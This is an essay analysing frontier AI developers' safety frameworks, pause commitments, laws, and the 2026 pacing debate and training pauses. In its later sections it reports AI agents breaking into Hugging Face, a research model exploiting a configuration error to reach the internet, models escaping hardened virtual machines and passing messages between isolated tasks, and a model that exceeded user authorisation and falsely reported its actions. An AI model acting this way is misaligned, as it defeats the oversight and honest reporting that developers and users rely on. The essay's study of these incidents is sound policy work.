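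- **Careful competitors.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

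The November determination may already satisfy half of the first condition. As Zinner reported, Anthropic based the determination on the models it expects to build, and the commitment covers a model the company will "imminently" develop. The other half is much harder to satisfy because Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models.

Even then, the delay could end before the safeguard was ready. Suppose Anthropic had a four-month lead and needed two years to reach SL4. If its competitors kept working at the same pace, they would catch up after about four months and Anthropic could resume, still twenty months short of SL4.

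The second commitment depends on the least careful competitor. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which commitment applies.

Neither commitment to delay applies if several companies are close together and at least one can't show that its safeguards are strong. A race is most dangerous in this situation, which is probably the one Anthropic is in now. The policy then requires Anthropic to disclose the risk but allows it to continue.

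Anthropic may still choose to pause even when none of the conditions in Appendix A apply. It clarified this in version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, and in the current text it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The clarification helps readers who took the appendix for a complete list of reasons to pause, but it adds no duty, since a company can always pause its own work.

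### OpenAI

OpenAI's rule is firmer on paper, since it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can specify a safeguard long before building it, but OpenAI also says that Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. A specification alone should therefore not be enough to resume work.

The rule covers models in development better than those already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) notes that OpenAI does not address withdrawing a model after release. It adds that the company's leaders can accept the remaining risk and act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can overrule them.

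OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's old footnote had no such minimum. However, OpenAI's minimum depends on the other developer's safeguards, so meeting it may not be very safe if those are weak.

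*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Meanwhile, OpenAI had made one new safeguard mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as a model it calls Sol. The safeguard uses classifiers that examine every token as the model works and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing cost.

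In September, OpenAI went further and wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, it would have to justify each run even if the model had not crossed a capability threshold. But it described full safety cases as something to work towards, so a developer might satisfy the rule with much weaker documentation at first.

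### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies mainly on delay: it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical levels. Stelling and colleagues examined version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, and found no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards were inadequate. That version also allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that from competitors' models, which version 2.0 had not allowed. Google DeepMind had previously said it would update safety cases through further attack tests and new analysis of threats, but in version 3.0 it said only that it might do so if necessary.

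In its 2025 framework, Meta clearly commits to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it describes. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta would not have to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their allowances for careless competitors as exceptions, whereas Meta's is part of the threshold itself, so Meta would not have to announce that it was relaxing anything.

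xAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This is an option rather than a commitment. In its February draft, xAI had said what it "would" do, but it replaced this with "may" throughout the August version and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

| Developer and version | If the safeguard is missing | Type of response | Main limit |
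|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pauses development and release | Stop | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Uses interim measures; failing that, withdraws the model or deletes the weights | Substitute, then stop | May lower its requirements if a dangerous rival lacks equivalents |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, own plans | Reports missed goals and may change them | Disclose or revise | Will "strive" not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it |
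| Anthropic, version 3.4, industry recommendations | Reports the gap; delays only in the first two cases in Appendix A | Disclose, sometimes delay | No duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | Holds back release until the safeguards are good enough | Delay | May lower its requirements to just above a rival's |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | Halts development | Stop | The same, and most of the safeguards are still unspecified |
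| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Holds back release until it has approved a safety case | Delay | May count only the risk it adds to competitors' |
| Meta, 2025 | Stops development | Stop | Only if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| xAI, August 2025 | May shut the system down for a time | Optional stop | xAI decides whether the risk is unjustifiable |

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Scores range from 0 to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks initially, and two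 others checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could fix much of the weakness, at least on paper, by adopting what others have already published.

One criterion is whether a company will put development on hold if it can't achieve a required safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI's "halt" is a commitment, which makes it much stronger than xAI's "may", but the two companies got the same score. The scale has no step between 25% and 50%, so the researchers' written reasons are more informative here than the scores.

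A commitment to stop also works poorly if nobody has defined the safeguard that would allow work to resume. OpenAI scored 10% for stating how much security is enough. Google DeepMind scored 75% on this because it uses RAND's levels, but its commitment to stop is weaker than OpenAI's. Measures against losing control of AI were the least developed of all safeguards, with a median score of 6%.

The researchers scored what companies had written, not what they did or how well it worked, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices or score well while ignoring its own framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety document that usually accompanies a model release, although it had committed to sharing test results. The researchers acknowledge that many scores involve judgement and that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve.

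Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer in force. Version 3 would probably score lower on the pause criterion, because Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause. It might score higher on the transparency criteria, because Risk Reports contain more than Anthropic had to publish before. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change publicly, and found that xAI and Google DeepMind had not clearly done so when they weakened their own policies.

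### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. They may also weaken the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to break a promise or change one secretly, but does not require developers to promise SL4 security or a pause.

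A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A security team of 100, the size RAND suggests for SL4, would cost $30 million a year at $300,000 per person. The fine alone would be a weak reason to build such a team, although the bad publicity might matter more.

The law may not apply to the most ambitious promises. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI also has a separate legal document, so falling short of the voluntary policy does not necessarily violate the framework that the law covers. A company can therefore set itself more demanding goals without risking a fine, but outsiders have to check which document contains a given promise.

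New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a developer to stop. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they agree to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Their security must at least protect against outside criminals and insiders. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to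 scrutiny by the AI Office, and the code does not require SL4 or SL5.

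## The argument for going ahead without the safeguards

Neither the frameworks nor the laws stop a developer from continuing in a close race without the safeguards its most dangerous models need. Anthropic defended this choice when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It did not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the frontier developers do.
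2. A single company cannot achieve some of the safeguards that the most dangerous models need.
3. If one company stops, its rivals will carry on.
4. A careful developer that falls behind loses its influence on the industry and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.
5. A careful developer that stops alone could therefore make the world less safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, also argued that a company will be tempted to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would badly hurt the company.

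In 2023, Anthropic hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the dangers would be obvious enough for governments to coordinate the safeguards it couldn't achieve alone. But as it explained in February, its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action by the rest of the industry, and safety won little support in the US federal government.

### Total risk and one company's share

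Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it makes the other four more dangerous, and in this example the risk from each would have to rise from 2% to more than about 2.5%. That could happen if the careful developer's customers and staff moved to careless competitors. But the remaining four might also take more care, because they would have one fewer rival.

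Critics object that the argument would justify any level of risk. If each developer's risk were 20%, the total would be 67%, and one developer stopping alone would increase that total if the risk from each of the others rose above about 24%. That is a slightly smaller proportional rise than in the first example, so the argument works at least as well when a catastrophe is likely as when it is unlikely.

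Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince the company of this, or how high the risk would have to be.

Anthropic could also reply that even at 67%, a company should ask what would happen if it stopped. That is true, but the company has options besides stopping alone or carrying on. It could delay a model for a few months, keep it away from AI research, or stop and use its money and reputation to persuade governments to act. An argument against one company stopping completely does not rule out any of these.

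### Safeguards that one company cannot achieve

Anthropic illustrated this premise with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. But Anthropic recommends only roughly SL4 for automated research, and a rich company could achieve most of that by itself, though its research and sales would suffer somewhat. The example therefore supports the narrower claim that one company can't reach the highest security levels quickly and still keep up with rivals who aren't trying to.

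Collective action could solve that problem. If every developer had to spend a year moving its research onto isolated machines, none would fall behind the others by doing so. This is a good argument for common rules, but it also means that the main obstacle to a single company reaching SL4 is the competitive disadvantage.

The premise is stronger for alignment. No company knows how to provide high assurance about a model that could deceive its overseers, and more money might not help. A joint slowdown would give researchers more time, but they might still fail.

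### Whether rivals would carry on

Anthropic's prediction about its rivals could be self-fulfilling. If every developer will stop only when the others do, they all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Critics add that announcing such a policy, especially by a company known for caution, signals a race to the bottom and gives less careful companies an excuse.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made some allowance for careless competitors in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic already had a similar exception in its 2024 policy, which it rewrote in 2026. This order is consistent with a race to the bottom, but it does not show that anyone copied Anthropic, because any company under commercial pressure could think of the same exception.

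Karnofsky replies that voluntary pauses were never the main purpose. In the earlier *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, he suggested that companies include escape clauses for cases where a less careful developer was close to overtaking them. He hoped that conditional promises would lead to regulation that would apply to everyone. When the regulation did not come, he thought it more honest to rely on public reporting than on a promise that the company would probably not keep.

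Being open about this is better than leaving a promise in place while planning to break it. But openness does not resolve the worry about signalling, because rivals respond to what Anthropic will do, whatever its reasons. The premise also depends on how rivals would behave if they had good reason to expect others to stop too, and Anthropic could not observe that in February.

### What a developer loses by falling behind

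Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt its safety practices. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

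Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, emphasizes this concession. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's lead draws other companies into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If the safety standards at the "top" are still badly inadequate, this is a poor trade. The premise depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by being second or third, which Amodei has not shown.

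A leading developer's restraint can also prompt others to follow. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, without waiting for other developers. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours. OpenAI announced its first agreements with evaluators about two months later.

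These examples show that a company can influence its rivals by acting first. They are weaker evidence that rivals would follow it into a long pause, because publishing a policy and admitting evaluators are much smaller sacrifices than giving up months of progress. Investors may tolerate some restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced a short delay to its next model. But one morning's trading is little evidence of how investors would react to a year without new models.

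The claim about safety research depends on which models the research requires. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because trying to solve alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

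If that is right, a developer that stopped training stronger models today could still do valuable research for some time. It would need income to pay for the work and, eventually, newer models. Amodei's account therefore supports the premise for a company that falls several generations behind, but not for one that delays a single generation.

### Promises that won trust and staff

Some people who follow Anthropic closely say that its employees repeatedly told them the old policy required the company to pause, and that people relied on those assurances when choosing where to work. On this view, Anthropic gained trust and staff by making a promise, then withdrew it when it became hard to keep.

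Karnofsky has replied that he saw few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He also expected a completely new kind of policy to change a lot. A careful reader of the old policy could have known the promise was conditional, but many people would reasonably have taken Anthropic's summary of it at face value.

Amodei's account of recruiting strengthens the objection. If thousands of candidates respond to Anthropic's responsible practices, then a promise to pause probably benefited the company even before it had to keep that promise. Dropping it may also make future cooperation harder, because rivals are less likely to slow down in return for Anthropic's word if they think it will rewrite its commitments under pressure. Agreements that outsiders can verify would reduce this problem because they require less trust.

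### Costly thresholds

Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff knew that if they said a model had crossed the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company would be required to have safeguards it might not have. The evidence was ambiguous enough to support either conclusion. Karnofsky thought this gave staff the wrong incentives, since the people judging the danger worked for the company that would have to provide the safeguards if they found it.

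The November determination gives this argument some support. Anthropic removed most of the binding consequences of meeting its automated-research threshold, and nine months later it declared that it had met the threshold. Nobody can tell whether it would have made the same declaration under the old rules.

Two cases are evidence against the argument. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being sure that its model needed it, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity despite its own rule on halting development. But each company released its model within days of the formal decision, so neither case shows what a developer would do if the decision meant a year's delay.

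A developer could keep strict consequences for crossing a threshold and still get an honest answer about whether it has crossed it by letting an outside evaluator decide. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, so an evaluator with enough access can reach such a judgement in time. But METR's figure was uncertain, and a company facing a long pause would have a strong incentive to dispute such an estimate or restrict the evaluator's access.

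### How much time secure weights buy

The value of keeping weights secret depends partly on how soon others will match the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

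If these gaps persist, perfect security would keep a newly released model's abilities from a thief for about three months in general, and six or seven months in hacking, before the thief could download a similar model. That seems a small benefit from SL5, which would take years to build. The same gaps also support Anthropic's case for continuing. If the company stopped now, models about as capable as its present public ones would probably be free to download by around March 2027, without the classifiers and monitoring that run on Anthropic's servers.

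But security can gain more time than the gap suggests, because the gap is measured from a model's release, and a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. If a developer kept a model internal for four months before releasing it, the model would be about seven months ahead of open ones when training ended. A state with lasting access to the developer's systems could also steal every new model and never fall behind.

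A few months also matter more when AI progress is fast. A rival that stole an automated researcher could use even a three-month lead to build a successor to it. Security therefore matters most for unreleased models that can speed up AI research. If open models will soon have an ability, defenders would do better to use the few months before then to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws.

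The same gap limits how far the leaders can slow down alone. If the leaders are three months ahead and halve their speed while the followers keep theirs, the followers catch up in six months. With a gap of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, catching up takes thirteen months. In his first essay Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment. On these assumptions, the leaders would lose most or all of their lead in a slowdown that long.

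The calculation assumes that followers would keep up their speed without a leader. If much of their progress comes from copying the leaders' methods and learning from their models' answers, they would slow down too. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself, because the need for a global agreement rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect that race too little to matter, and that it isn't clear which country they would favour. Both arguments are more convincing for modest delays than for a pause of several years.

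Anthropic itself argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Restricting chip exports could preserve more of that lead while American developers slowed down. Amodei supports several bills for this purpose, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, competition from China is a weaker reason to continue than competition between American companies, which a single government could regulate.

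### The call for pacing in September 2026

Amodei published his first essay on September 12. He worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

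Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and protect each model, and letting outsiders confirm this, rather than halting training.

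Several rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes a leading developer saying that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

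These statements suggest that several companies would slow down if they trusted the others to do the same. They don't prove that any would, but they make it harder to assume that rivals would carry on regardless. Let G be what a company gains if everyone slows down instead of racing, L what it loses if it slows down alone, and p the chance that the others keep their word. Slowing down is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). The company has to be more than 75% sure of the others if L is three times G, but only more than 50% sure if L and G are equal.

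Outside evaluators could raise p by checking whether companies comply. Short, easily reversed steps would lower L. A plan that begins with checks and small delays is therefore easier to start than an immediate halt, even if everyone eventually wants the halt.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests, and that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked for a slowdown. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a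 promise, but it can't make the company stop.

### The White House accord and antitrust law

President Trump at first rejected pacing, saying it would help China, and called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech. But on September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that includes "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its terms amounted to pressing ahead and letting the industry police itself. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

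Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord shows that the leading companies and the White House can agree on common safety practices within weeks. But it was voluntary and set no limit on the pace of AI development, so it does not show that they can agree to slow down.

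The US government may have more power to enforce a slowdown than Anthropic suggested in February. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh describes. Stopping sales is simpler than checking what a company trains in private, but these actions show that the main obstacle in the United States is a lack of political will rather than a lack of power.

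Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It calls on policymakers to protect such cooperation more clearly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. There is reason for concern, since companies could use the same meeting to agree on safety measures and to arrange to keep out new competitors. A law that applied to every frontier developer would make a private agreement unnecessary.

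### A speed limit in law

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued for negligence.

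The speed limit is the most concrete part. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85.

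Häggström optimistically supposes that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six of the voluntary version's 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six of the proposed legal version's 60- to 90-day waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The legal version is therefore a serious measure, while the voluntary one is mainly a test of whether a company can follow such a rule and outsiders can verify it.

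### OpenAI's limits on ability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, another of the company's leaders, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards and became more capable themselves.

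Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested measuring ability by perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

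This resembles Anthropic's original policy, which also made further development depend on safeguards, except that all companies would use the same scale. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

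Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, through which models later learn to solve science problems and write code. A company held to a limit on perplexity alone could therefore keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning, an unfortunate side effect because faulty tasks in that training can teach models to cheat. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

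Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, benchmark scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a complete freeze on perplexity would make two years of progress take a little under four. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under such a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

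A slowdown by half would still be valuable, and developers could combine perplexity with other measures. Agreeing on when the safeguards were good enough to pass a limit would be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic can both calculate perplexity to several decimal places, but neither has a comparable measure of how well it understands its models.

### What each side would have to show

By December 2026 it was no longer reasonable to treat coordination as simply out of reach. The leading American developers had publicly supported some form of pacing, and two of them had published data to help measure it. But no company had accepted a binding limit, Congress had not passed a law imposing one, and China had not agreed to slow down.

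To justify continuing, Anthropic would have to show that stopping would increase the risk from its competitors by more than it reduced the risk from Anthropic itself. It could estimate how much of its influence depends on being first, and name costly safeguards that other companies adopted because of it. It would also need to explain why a shorter delay would not work, and state a level of total risk at which it would stop regardless of what its rivals did. It could publish these estimates in its Risk Reports, and METR could check them.

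Those who want Anthropic to stop on its own would have to show either that at least one competitor or government would respond, or that Anthropic's share of the risk is large enough to make stopping worthwhile even if none did. The quick agreement on evaluators supports their case a little. A better test would be whether a rival slows down in response to a delay that costs a leading company substantial revenue.

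Supporters of pacing have to show that their limits would hold when a company badly wanted to break them. Inspectors would need to detect a hidden training run or a model used during its waiting period, and someone would need the power to impose a penalty larger than the value of getting ahead. Supporters would also have to say what researchers must achieve during the extra time, since a company that slowed down for a year without improving its safeguards would then face the same choice again.

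## What developers have done when safeguards fell short

Between April and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back a model or stopped training because a safeguard was not good enough. Each decision set them back by weeks rather than years. These cases are better evidence than the frameworks of what a developer will do when caution means losing customers or time.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

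On April 7 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release, according to a timeline in The Next Web. In internal tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic did not have a reliable way to let the public use the model without also helping criminals.

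None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, so the company was using its own judgement. Outsiders could partly check its reasons. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose a national security risk too.

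Within days, Anthropic faced a backlash for downgrading some of Fable's answers without telling users, and a spokesperson told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US government then restricted both Fable and Mythos, which kept them off the market for 20 days. Anthropic disagreed with the decision. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, the rule would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them.

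Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Within one month, the government had delayed two companies' models after the companies had decided to release them. Anthropic had lifted its own restriction when it thought its safeguards were ready, and the government, the only outside body with the power to overrule that decision, did so almost at once.

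### The pauses after the July break-ins

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On August 7, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI also paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

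The Astra delay came closer than any other in 2026 to following a written rule, since OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI continued training and tests that met the new controls, although it did not describe the safeguards for a Critical model until September 1. On a strict reading of the rule, it should have stopped all work. OpenAI could answer that in August it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and was acting early as a precaution. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

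OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money the delay cost. It let safety and alignment work move to the new, more secure systems first, which was sensible because much of the extra time from a pause is wasted if safety research stops too.

Under one of the August changes, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. Fortune reported that the teams have to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

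The new monitoring soon detected that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, OpenAI had described controls meant to ensure that no single compromise would open a path to the internet, but it was still installing them when the September error gave the model access.

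OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. In October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research said the same week that they had also found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. This was more outside checking than most of these pauses received, but the evaluators announced their findings three weeks after training restarted, so the restart apparently did not depend on their approval.

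Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own July incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old work. Requiring a result is better than setting a return date because a team that is behind can't simply wait, though Anthropic set the criteria itself.

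Gizmodo noted that Anthropic gave no date for resuming the outside cybersecurity tests it had paused. The pause has drawbacks for safety as well as for the company, because outside testers are among the few people who can find out whether a new model is dangerous before its release. Until the tests resume, the company has to rely more on its own.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

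Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Doing worse on both is more serious than doing worse on only one, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its actions is much harder to correct.

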